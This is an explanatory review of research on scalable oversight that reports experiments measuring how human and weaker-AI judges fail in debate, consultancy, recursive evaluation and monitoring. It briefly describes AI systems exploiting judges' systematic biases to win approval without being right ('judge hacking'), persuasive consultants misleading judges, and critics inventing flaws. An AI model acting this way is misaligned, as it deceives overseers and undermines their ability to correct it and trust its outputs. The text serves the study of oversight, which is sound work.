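# How human overseers' errors affect debate, recursive evaluation and monitoring of AI

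## The protocols and the ways an overseer can be wrong

Oversight protocols are procedures that help a person judge the work of an AI system that may know more than the person does. They address the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to keep telling good AI output from bad once the output becomes too difficult, or too plentiful, for people to check by themselves. Each protocol relies at some point on human judgment. The overseer is the person who makes that judgment, or an AI model standing in for that person. People make mistakes, so a protocol that would work with a perfect overseer may work badly with a real one. An overseer who gives a verdict on an answer or an argument is called a judge.

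Some tasks need no protocol. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as classifying an image. Other tasks are beyond a person's ability to perform but easy to judge. For example, anyone can see whether a robot landed a backflip, even though nobody could do one in the robot's body. Answers are harder to judge when they contain a flaw too subtle for a person to detect alone. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

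The difficulty also affects training. Developers train language models partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

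### Four protocols

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, and at the end a human judge decides who is right. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The person leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Only the agent the judge sides with wins, so each has a reason to look for holes in the other's case. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues left for experiments to test. To save human time, they also proposed training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most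 debates. The model could learn people's habitual mistakes and repeat them in debates that those people never read.

Consultancy is debate without the opponent. One AI argues for one answer, and the judge, who can see both possible answers, questions it and then chooses. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison condition for debate and had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a worst case of RLHF. In open consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it would itself give. A judge who always agrees with the consultant will therefore be right half the time in the first version, and as often as the AI is in the open version. The deference baseline is the accuracy an overseer would reach by always accepting the AI's own answer. A protocol that leaves people below this baseline has made them less accurate than simple trust would. Consultancy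 relies on human judgment both in the questions the judge thinks to ask and in the verdict, and nobody in the conversation has a reason to contradict the consultant.

Recursive evaluation means judging a hard output through smaller judgments. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises iterated amplification, in which the training signal for a hard question comes from combining answers to easier sub-questions. Another version uses a critic, an AI that points out flaws in a proposed answer for the judge to consider. Because the critic may also be wrong, Irving and colleagues imagined critiques of the critique, and so on until they reach something a person can judge. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes recursive reward modelling, which trains models to predict human preferences and then uses them to give feedback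 to other models. In all of these methods, people judge small items and nobody has to judge the whole, so a mistake on a small item can affect the final verdict.

Monitoring means reviewing an AI's outputs or actions during or after its work, with the power to intervene when something looks wrong. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes it as a move from commanding to supervising, in which the person watches ongoing behaviour, intervenes when necessary and divides limited attention among several agents. People must decide which outputs to review, or write the rule that makes an agent stop and ask, and then judge whether what they see calls for action. They can be wrong at either step. Frequent interruptions cause delay and use up attention, while rare ones can allow irreversible errors.

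### Kinds of error

A cashier who miscounts a stack of notes has made a random error, since a second count would probably come out right. A teacher who gives higher marks for neat handwriting is making a systematic error, because neatly written essays will get the same undeserved marks next week.

Whether more judging helps depends on whether the errors are systematic. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of questions and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If all three are wrong on the same questions, the vote is still wrong on 20%, and adding more judges who make the same mistakes would not help. Real groups usually fall somewhere in between, with correlated errors, so several judges tend to be wrong on the same questions. Irving and colleagues noted that a model that learns from human examples can improve on them only by removing the unsystematic errors.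 The systematic errors remain, and an AI can exploit them to win the judge's approval without being right, which researchers call judge hacking.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate and recursive reward modelling may fail because they offer no good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten small verdicts in favour of an answer give much weaker support than they appear to if one misunderstanding produced them all.

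Overseers can also err in two directions, by accepting a wrong output (a miss) or by rejecting a right one (a false alarm). A single accuracy figure combines the two, so it can hide a very high rate of one of them. If 90% of an AI's outputs are right, an overseer who approves everything is 90% accurate but misses every error.

Steps that reduce misses often add false alarms. Zhang and colleagues study a review in which a person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, and rejects it at the first failure. Each added check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim would pass ten independent checks only about 60% of the time.

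### Five limits on human supervision

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, May 2026) argues that making an AI system behave as people want involves human judgment at every stage, from curating training data to auditing the system and overseeing it in use. The paper names five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification limited by expertise.

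Biased judgment is the main source of systematic error. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists some of the mechanisms: an irrelevant third option can shift people's preference between two others, an early number can bias later estimates toward it, and people stop searching too soon. Recchia and colleagues add two that matter when people review a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. Confirmation bias is the broader habit of favouring whatever fits one's existing beliefs. Style can also bias judgment. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) selected four weaknesses that a debater could exploit through text alone: people favour whatever comes first, prefer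 longer text, defer to jargon, and miss logical fallacies.

When values are contested, people disagree about what a good output is, and their views shift with context and over time. Two reasonable people can disagree in this way without either making an error, so "reliability" no longer has a clear meaning. Experiments on overseer error mostly avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, which leaves it largely untested. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes that people hold stronger beliefs about politically polarised topics, but that these topics often lack an agreed truth against which to score a judge.

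Overseers can also make errors because their attention is limited. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats the burden on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the load each one imposes, so a rise in submissions can cancel out any reduction in the load per submission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. An overloaded reviewer's errors may be random at first, but they become systematic once the reviewer approves by reflex.

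Counterfactual reasoning is thinking about what would happen, or would have happened, if things had gone differently. Overseers need a lot of it to judge an AI's plan, because they have to compare the plan with alternatives the AI didn't offer and consider consequences that haven't happened yet. For example, a reviewer can watch a repaired program run correctly and fail to imagine the input that would break it.

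Debate addresses limited expertise more directly than it addresses an overseer's other gaps, since the opposing AI is supposed to supply the knowledge that the judge lacks. The judge may still be unable to use that knowledge.

### What it takes to catch an error

An overseer catches a flaw only if they see the output, the protocol draws their attention to the flaw, and they recognise it as a flaw.

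Review coverage is the share of outputs that an overseer examines, and it limits what even a highly skilled overseer can catch. Monitoring is the protocol most vulnerable to this limit. In debate and consultancy experiments, the judge normally sees every disputed answer, so coverage is complete by design.

An overseer can see an answer without seeing what is wrong with it. In the vacation debate, the person saw the suggestion of Bali but had not thought about the passport until the other agent raised it. Michael and colleagues designed their experiment so that judges depended on the debaters in this way. The judges answered questions about a story they could not read, relying on the debaters' arguments and on short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. On average, a round of debate could expose at most 1.8% of the story. If neither debater quoted the decisive line, the judge had no way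 of knowing it existed.

The recognition rate is the chance that an overseer identifies an error in an output they examine, and it depends on the overseer's own ability. Anyone can understand a flaw such as a late passport, but a judge may not understand a gap in step 40 of a proof even after a critic has pointed to it. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw in a debate is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. Recursive evaluation is meant to raise the recognition rate by making each item small enough to understand. However, the same process that shows a judge real flaws can also present invented ones, and a judge who mistakes an invented flaw for a real one rejects a sound answer.

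### Four ways to vary the overseer's reliability

To find out how much a protocol depends on its overseer, researchers need overseers who are wrong in known or controlled ways. They have four main methods.

The easiest design to run uses a weaker AI model as a stand-in for the human judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses this design to compare debate with consultancy and with judging the answer alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) deliberately weakens an AI judge to see whether extra rounds of debate make up for it. (RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which a model supplies the feedback.) Models are fast and never drop out, so a study can collect far more decisions from them. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges and 507 by people. But a weaker model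 may not make the same errors as a person. Liu and colleagues note that some biases in model judgments resemble human ones and others differ, and Carro and colleagues caution that people and language models differ in more than capability. Judging a debate may also be an unfamiliar task for a model that has learned to answer questions directly, for reasons unrelated to how a non-expert thinks.

Experimenters can keep human judges and sort them by prior belief. Carro and colleagues first found out whether each participant held a true or a false general belief about a topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft have ever existed, and balanced the two groups. This lets them count both the false beliefs that a debate corrects and the true ones it overturns. The sorting doesn't capture other sources of error, such as fatigue or a weakness for jargon. Experimenters also don't assign the beliefs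 at random, so people who start out wrong may differ from the rest in other ways. With AI judges, experimenters can write the belief into the instructions, but a model that then sticks to it may only be following instructions.

Another approach is to show people an AI answer whose accuracy the experimenters know. Recchia and colleagues used questions on which the model was right 75% of the time and told participants only that it was correct most of the time. Someone who always deferred to the AI would therefore score 75%, and splitting the questions by whether the AI was right separates justified trust from missed errors. This design is closer to ordinary use than assigned-answer consultancy, where the judge never learns what the AI would have said unprompted. However, only a quarter of the questions test how people respond to a wrong answer, which reduces statistical power. The design also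 doesn't test an AI trained to persuade. The wrong answers are the model's honest mistakes, and an AI that had learned to win over evaluators might present its errors far more convincingly.

Theorists can assume a limit on the human error rate instead of measuring it with participants. Zhang and colleagues assume two bounds, one on how often a check lets a false claim pass and one on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. In their example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule by checking one requirement at random. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, a single check has a 1 in 200 chance of picking that requirement, and the organiser may still misread the entry. Zhang and colleagues observe that other formal work on debate defines what is correct by human judgments, so those judgments cannot be wrong.

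When a limit is assumed, each application has to supply its own value. The bound on false claims also has to hold whatever has been said earlier in the conversation, because the AI's replies can influence which question the person asks next. An error rate from ordinary questions does not establish this, since a capable AI could lead the person toward the questions on which people do worst.

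## People checking an AI answer they have already seen

People who check an AI's work have usually seen its answer first. For example, a lawyer who asks a chatbot whether a piece of evidence is admissible reads the reply and then decides how far to trust it. This setup is called open consultancy, and the score to beat is the deference baseline, which is the accuracy people would get by always accepting the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues set this baseline at 75% and gave people internet access, about 20 minutes per question and, in half the cases, a list of things to look up. On average, people scored slightly below the baseline.

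### Twenty minutes of research per question

The 106 participants were freelancers in the UK. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions, twelve each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Recchia and colleagues reworded the law and surgery questions so that a web search would not bring up the originals, and experts confirmed the correct answers. The AI was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and they chose the questions so that it was right on exactly nine of the twelve in each subject.

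For each question, participants used a slider to rate how likely each answer was to be correct, once before seeing GPT-4's answer and again after reading the answer and its reasoning. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using any other AI, and set the slider a last time.

Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its own answer, each with a priority label. In an example from the extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, one item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word. GPT-4 translated that word as "cry" in one option and "scream" in the other, and picked the "cry" option. Its two high-priority research questions asked what each of those words means, and a low-priority one asked about idioms.

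Participants with the research questions scored 73% and those without them scored 74%, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Always accepting the AI's answer would have given 36 right answers out of 48. Rejecting a wrong answer adds a point to that total and rejecting a right one removes a point, so an average of 74%, or about 35.5 questions, means that people rejected slightly more right answers than wrong ones. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions in 48, so it could have missed a small benefit from the research questions, although participants who had them scored slightly lower.

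The research questions may even have lowered scores at first. Among the first 67 participants, those who received the questions scored significantly lower than those who didn't (72% against 74%). Among the remaining 39, those who received them scored 75% and the others 74%. Between the two rounds, the researchers had added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and allowed people to search for longer than 20 minutes. They had also stopped telling people who finished early to use the remaining time to verify claims in the AI's answer. Any of these changes could have removed the effect. But the second round was small and the comparison between rounds was exploratory, so the evidence that the questions lowered scores is weak.

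Ten other people answered the questions by web search alone, without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and another two scored 50% and 58%. People who had seen GPT-4's answers clustered near GPT-4's own accuracy, as one would expect if they mostly deferred to it. The unaided group was too small to show how much the AI's answers helped weak researchers or held back strong ones.

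### Growing surer of wrong answers

Participants' confidence, recorded on a slider, moved on average toward GPT-4's answer when they read it and further toward it after their research. The overall shift was smaller when GPT-4 was wrong, so participants could partly tell its good answers from its bad ones. Even so, they were more confident in its wrong answers after 20 minutes of research than before.

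It makes sense to move toward an AI that is usually right, so the first of those shifts is not necessarily automation bias. The second is harder to defend. A particular search can mislead even someone who weighs evidence correctly, but over many wrong answers, useful research should lower that person's confidence on average, and useless research should leave it unchanged. A rise suggests that people took evidence as supporting the answer when it did not.

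Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, and the participants' notes show how it could happen. One person, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Another followed all the research prompts about a medical condition, found nothing that contradicted the AI, and concluded that it must be right. Both took the lack of contrary evidence as a reason for more confidence, though they may have searched in the wrong places.

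A third participant looked up each suggested question to see whether the result agreed with GPT-4's answer, reasoning that a mismatch could expose a mistake. This method is sensible if the questions test the weak part of the answer. But if GPT-4 defines hearsay correctly and then applies the wrong exception, looking up the definition will confirm what GPT-4 wrote without revealing the mistake.

Many of the suggested questions were of little use. Recchia and colleagues asked experts which suggestions for the twelve items GPT-4 got wrong would probably lead a non-expert toward the right answer. The experts picked 28 of 72 (39%), including 10 of 18 in surgery but only 4 of 18 in Lojban. GPT-4's priority labels helped a little, since the experts picked an average of 55% of its high-priority suggestions. Every wrong answer came with at least one useful suggestion, but participants had to identify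 it and follow it up in the time available.

The suggestions also made people more doubtful of GPT-4's answers, but only when those answers were right. People who received suggestions moved less toward its right answers than the others did, and just as much toward its wrong ones.

Another possible explanation for the rising confidence is that online sources led people into the same mistakes that GPT-4 made after training on similar text. Such correlated errors would call for a different remedy, because hiding the AI's answer until people had done their own research might reduce confirmation bias but would not protect them from misleading sources. The main experiment cannot separate the two explanations, since everyone in it had seen the AI's answer before searching.

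### Seeing the case for both answers

Before the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary study with 192 people, who could question the AI but not search the web. Each person answered four questions, each on a different subject, with the help of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. When asked directly, the model got exactly three of the four right. Half the participants first read two short arguments by the model, one for each possible answer.

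People were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model. Afterwards, those who had not seen the paired arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had seen them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. The study found no significant overall benefit from the arguments.

The extended version by Recchia and colleagues separates the questions by whether the model was right. People who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who had not on the questions the model got wrong, and not clearly less accurate on those it got right. They had also moved less toward the model's answer. The model got only one question in four wrong, so even an eight-point improvement on those questions would raise overall accuracy by only two points. The improvement on those questions is the most encouraging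 result in the paper, but it comes from an exploratory analysis and needs a study designed to test it. The main experiment did not retest it because the paired arguments were replaced with research questions, which brought no significant improvement when GPT-4 was wrong.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them still answered correctly. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out how. In 20, the model gave the correct answer this time. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. The other 12 included participants who made slips, such as choosing the opposite of the answer they intended, and participants who learned nothing useful from the model. Successful questioning therefore accounts for about one in five of the 192 cases.

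Participants had received advice on how to cross-examine the model, including resetting the conversation to see whether it would repeat its claims. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deception.

### How a team can beat the AI without catching its errors

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI model. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model does better than lay people but worse than experts, so experts' answers can later show how well the lay people did. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialised subjects. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test based on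 stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question. On both tests, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone.

| Accuracy | Exam questions (MMLU) | Long stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

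The experiment was small. Bowman and colleagues counted four participants on each test, after excluding a fifth participant who did far better than the others without help. Unlike real overseers, participants also learned the correct answer after every question.

Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts to see where the gain came from. On the exam questions, longer conversations went with less accurate answers, the opposite of what might be expected if people had been catching the model's errors by cross-examining it. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The pattern was stronger when the experiment was repeated with a better model.

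Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The transcripts fit this account but do not prove it, because people would probably have longer conversations about hard questions whatever their strategy.

Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and the model is right with probability *m* whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers to the model on the rest, the pair's accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*. The gain over the model alone is *k*(1 − *m*), because the person's knowledge helps only on questions the model gets wrong.

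Someone who knows 30% of the answers can raise accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when correcting a model that is right 75% of the time, but by only 0.6 points when the model is right 98% of the time. These gains require the person to recognize which answers they know. If they are sure of a wrong answer on another 1% of the questions and overrule the better model there, they lose nearly a full point, more than the 0.6 points they gained.

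Bowman and colleagues' exam results are close to what this formula predicts. Each question had four options, so people who scored 57.2% on their own could have known about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they work with a model that is also right 57.2% of the time, the formula predicts a score of 75.6%, and the actual score was 75.4%. Using the model's accuracy with the best prompting raises the prediction to 80.4%. People and models tend to do well on some of the same questions, which would make the gain smaller. Still, the calculation shows that a team could score this well without anyone finding a flaw in the model's reasoning.

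A good fit does not show that people used the strategy. The same calculation gives between 72% and 77% for the story questions, a range that includes the actual 76.8%. Yet Recchia and colleagues think the strategy would have been little use there, because people did not have time to read the stories, and conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. Some participants described a better method. They asked the model for a quotation containing the answer, then looked for it in the story. This lets a person check a claim without trusting the model or reading 5,000 words, but only if there is a reliable text to check against.

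### Later tests against open consultancy

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple protocols they tested, on questions with two possible answers. Expert judges might do better than lay people. Recchia and colleagues did not test debate over several turns, which Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), including Recchia, have since studied in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

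GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably get more of the same questions right. Repeating the experiment at 75% accuracy would then require harder questions, which lay people would know even less about. GPT-4 also lacked the training in persuasion that the original proposal for open consultancy calls for.

At the time, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Other recent experiments do not settle this, because they used a different comparison or different judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Some judges who stayed wrong also grew more confident, about twice as much after consultancy as after debate. But the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer,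 so this was not open consultancy. Carro and colleagues also used human judges, but their consultant argued for each of the two answers in separate sessions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a closer comparison, in which the judge sees only the answer the AI itself gave, but the judges were AI models.

One study with human judges did get more accurate results than deferring to the AI would have, by controlling which cases people judged and what they saw. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested fact-checking at Google DeepMind. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The rater was right 87.7% of the time, while people working without its help were right 75.1%, or 80.6% when several of them voted.

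Jain and colleagues ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the people's majority vote instead when no more than 62% of the valid verdicts agreed. This left 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict or reasoning. Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. The evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, although this benefit disappeared as people gained practice.

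The gain depended on the AI having lower confidence in the verdicts it got wrong. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave among the best results on these same sentences, so the reported gain may be slightly too high, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. Their figures imply that the AI rater made about 236 errors, including about 125 among the 1,638 sentences it judged with higher confidence. The combined system accepted those verdicts without human review, so better human judgment on the other 280 sentences could not have corrected these 125 or so errors.

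## A weak judge helped by a stronger critic

In open consultancy, nobody contradicts the AI. A second AI acting as a critic can point out flaws that the judge would have overlooked. Experiments with such critics have given mixed results, which depended heavily on how much the judge could already see.

### Debate experiments from 2022 to 2024

Two experiments with human judges in 2022 found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. Sometimes the workers also saw short extracts that hired writers had chosen as evidence, and sometimes they saw the extracts with a written argument for each answer. The extracts made the workers more accurate, but the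 arguments did not improve accuracy further.

One possible reason was that neither argument replied to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* and gave judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges with little reason to abstain were right 75% of the time without arguments and 72% with both rounds, a difference that was not significant.

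The results improved when judges could not read the story at all. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after consultancy with a person. When GPT-4 replaced the people, the advantage of debate disappeared (78% after debate, 80% after consultancy), partly because GPT-4 quoted far less of the story and often repeated quotations.

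Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved AI debaters' arguments by generating 16 versions of each and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were then right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more from the extra skill, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

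Those gains show that debaters can pass hidden evidence to a judge, but not whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence and reasons less well than the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations on nine tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, the judge did better with debate than alone. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate helped slightly or not at all.

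Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but assigned consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. The comparison is more useful when the AI chooses which answer to defend. Judges found a consultant equally convincing whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. In debates over self-chosen answers, they rejected many more of the wrong answers and accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

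### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) returned to the harder case in which nothing is hidden from the judge. It used 976 competitive programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

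One AI, the proposer, writes an answer. A critic, which is the same model in a different role, reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model marks the answer correct or incorrect. The baseline, open consultancy, has no critic. Neither role requires the model to argue for something it judges false. In the coding task, the instructions also called the exercise collaborative and said that the critic would lose by objecting to a correct program. The experiment therefore tested honest critics that make mistakes, not critics that try to mislead.

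Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. When 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer scores only 43 out of 100.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
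| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped three of the five judges. For the other two, the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about three to five points.

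Most of the improvement over consultancy came from fewer misses. The published error rates imply that Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after consultancy and about 33% after debate, while its false alarms hardly changed. If the verdicts are used as rewards in training, each miss rewards a wrong answer.

The 14-point gain on code is partly due to the judge's instructions. Under them, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the program, which made the small judge worse when it had no critic. With simpler instructions, its score after consultancy rose and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. With a stronger judge and the original instructions, the gain was 3.3 points. With both changes, it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The score after debate stayed between 83 and 85 in all of these versions, so the benefit shrank because the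 judge needed less help. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the logic puzzles with simpler instructions, so those two gains may also be too high.

The gain did not come simply from giving the judge more text. On code, adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer, made no significant difference to Qwen3.5-35B's score and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 5.6 points.

### The two conditions

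Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The first condition is visible in the error rates. Converted to plain accuracy, they come out as follows.

| Judge | Judge reading the answer alone | Critic | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 88% |
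| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 78% |

For the first three judges, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge alone, and after the debate the judge did about as well as the critic. The last two judges had little or nothing to gain. Even without a critic, all five judges beat the deference baseline, which here is the share of problems the debater solves.

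Whether a judge gains from a debater's criticism depends on how the debater compares with that particular judge. Every debater was better at checking an answer than at producing one, including the two whose judges gained nothing, so that advantage alone does not predict a gain.

To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus model read transcripts and record whether the judge had checked the answer itself, for example by tracing the program or constructing a counterexample. gpt-oss-20B had done so for 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. When these two judges saw only the answer and the critic's opening speech, the rates were 16% and 25%. The three judges that gained still checked at least 91% of the time in both versions of debate.

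No person verified the AI reviewer's labels, and each rate for code comes from only 51 to 89 verdicts. A fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling noise, although the reviewer could have misread how some judges worked. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the change. gpt-oss-20B was about as accurate after debate as before, because it had replaced its own work with the claims of a critic that was roughly as good.

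The five pairings cannot show the effect of each condition separately, because both held in the three pairings that improved and both failed in the two that did not. Improvement may not strictly require both. A judge who copied a more accurate critic would also improve, and in these three pairings copying would have given almost the same accuracy as checking. Checking becomes essential when the critic is dishonest, which this experiment did not test. A critic no more accurate than the judge could also help if the two made mistakes on different answers, but only a judge who checked could work out which of them was right in a given case.

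### Errors a critic can repair

One of the programming tasks was to build a tree, a branching network of points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. The proposer's program refused totals smaller than the number of points, *n*, although the smallest achievable total is 2*n* − 1. With three points, it should also have refused 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the sample inputs from the problem statement, found that they worked, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again, tried a small case that neither debater had run, and rejected the program. The judge was able to understand the flaw but had not thought to check the minimum on its own.

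gpt-oss-20B received equally useful help with another program and wasted it. The critic warned that the program failed when the input was zero, where it should print 1 and in fact printed 4. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. No such rule existed. It then dismissed the critic's objection with 99% confidence. Another critic making the same point would have met the same fate, so the remedy has to change the judge, or take the check out of its hands by running the program.

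A critic also can't correct a mistake that it shares with the judge. In almost all the misses on the logic puzzles, the judge accepted the proposer's rule and confirmed that the answer followed from it, without checking whether the rule fitted the examples. The critics usually missed errors for the same reason, and a critic that has accepted the wrong rule will tell the judge that there is no error.

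Critics sometimes invented flaws, objecting to a correct answer in 1% to 2% of the logic puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false objection is less likely to convince the judge on a puzzle, because the judge can compare the objection with several worked examples. On code, a critic can trace the program line by line, skip one step and reach a wrong result that looks convincing to anyone who doesn't run the program.

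A critic that agrees with a correct answer can also prevent a false alarm. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve few of the puzzles itself, and it rejected many correct grids when it saw the answer alone. These false alarms made up 21% of all its verdicts. When it read the proposer's defence, false alarms fell to 2.5%, but misses rose from 16% to 28%. When it read the critic's first message instead, false alarms fell to 0.8% and misses rose only to 19%.

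### One critique was enough

The judges that benefited from debate got nearly all of that benefit from the critic's first message. Removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of their verdicts unchanged and did not measurably change their scores. For the larger Qwen pair, it also cut the cost per problem from about 6 cents to 2.

Only Qwen3-4B's verdicts changed often. The later speeches moved 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, with almost no effect on its error rate.

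Earlier experiments suggest the same thing. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not help either.

This fits poorly with the original argument for debate, in which each side exposes the other's lies over a series of replies. But a rebuttal has little to expose when the critic gains nothing by lying. Replies may matter more when debaters are dishonest or are trained on the verdicts, but Elasky and colleagues tested neither case.

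### When the gap grows

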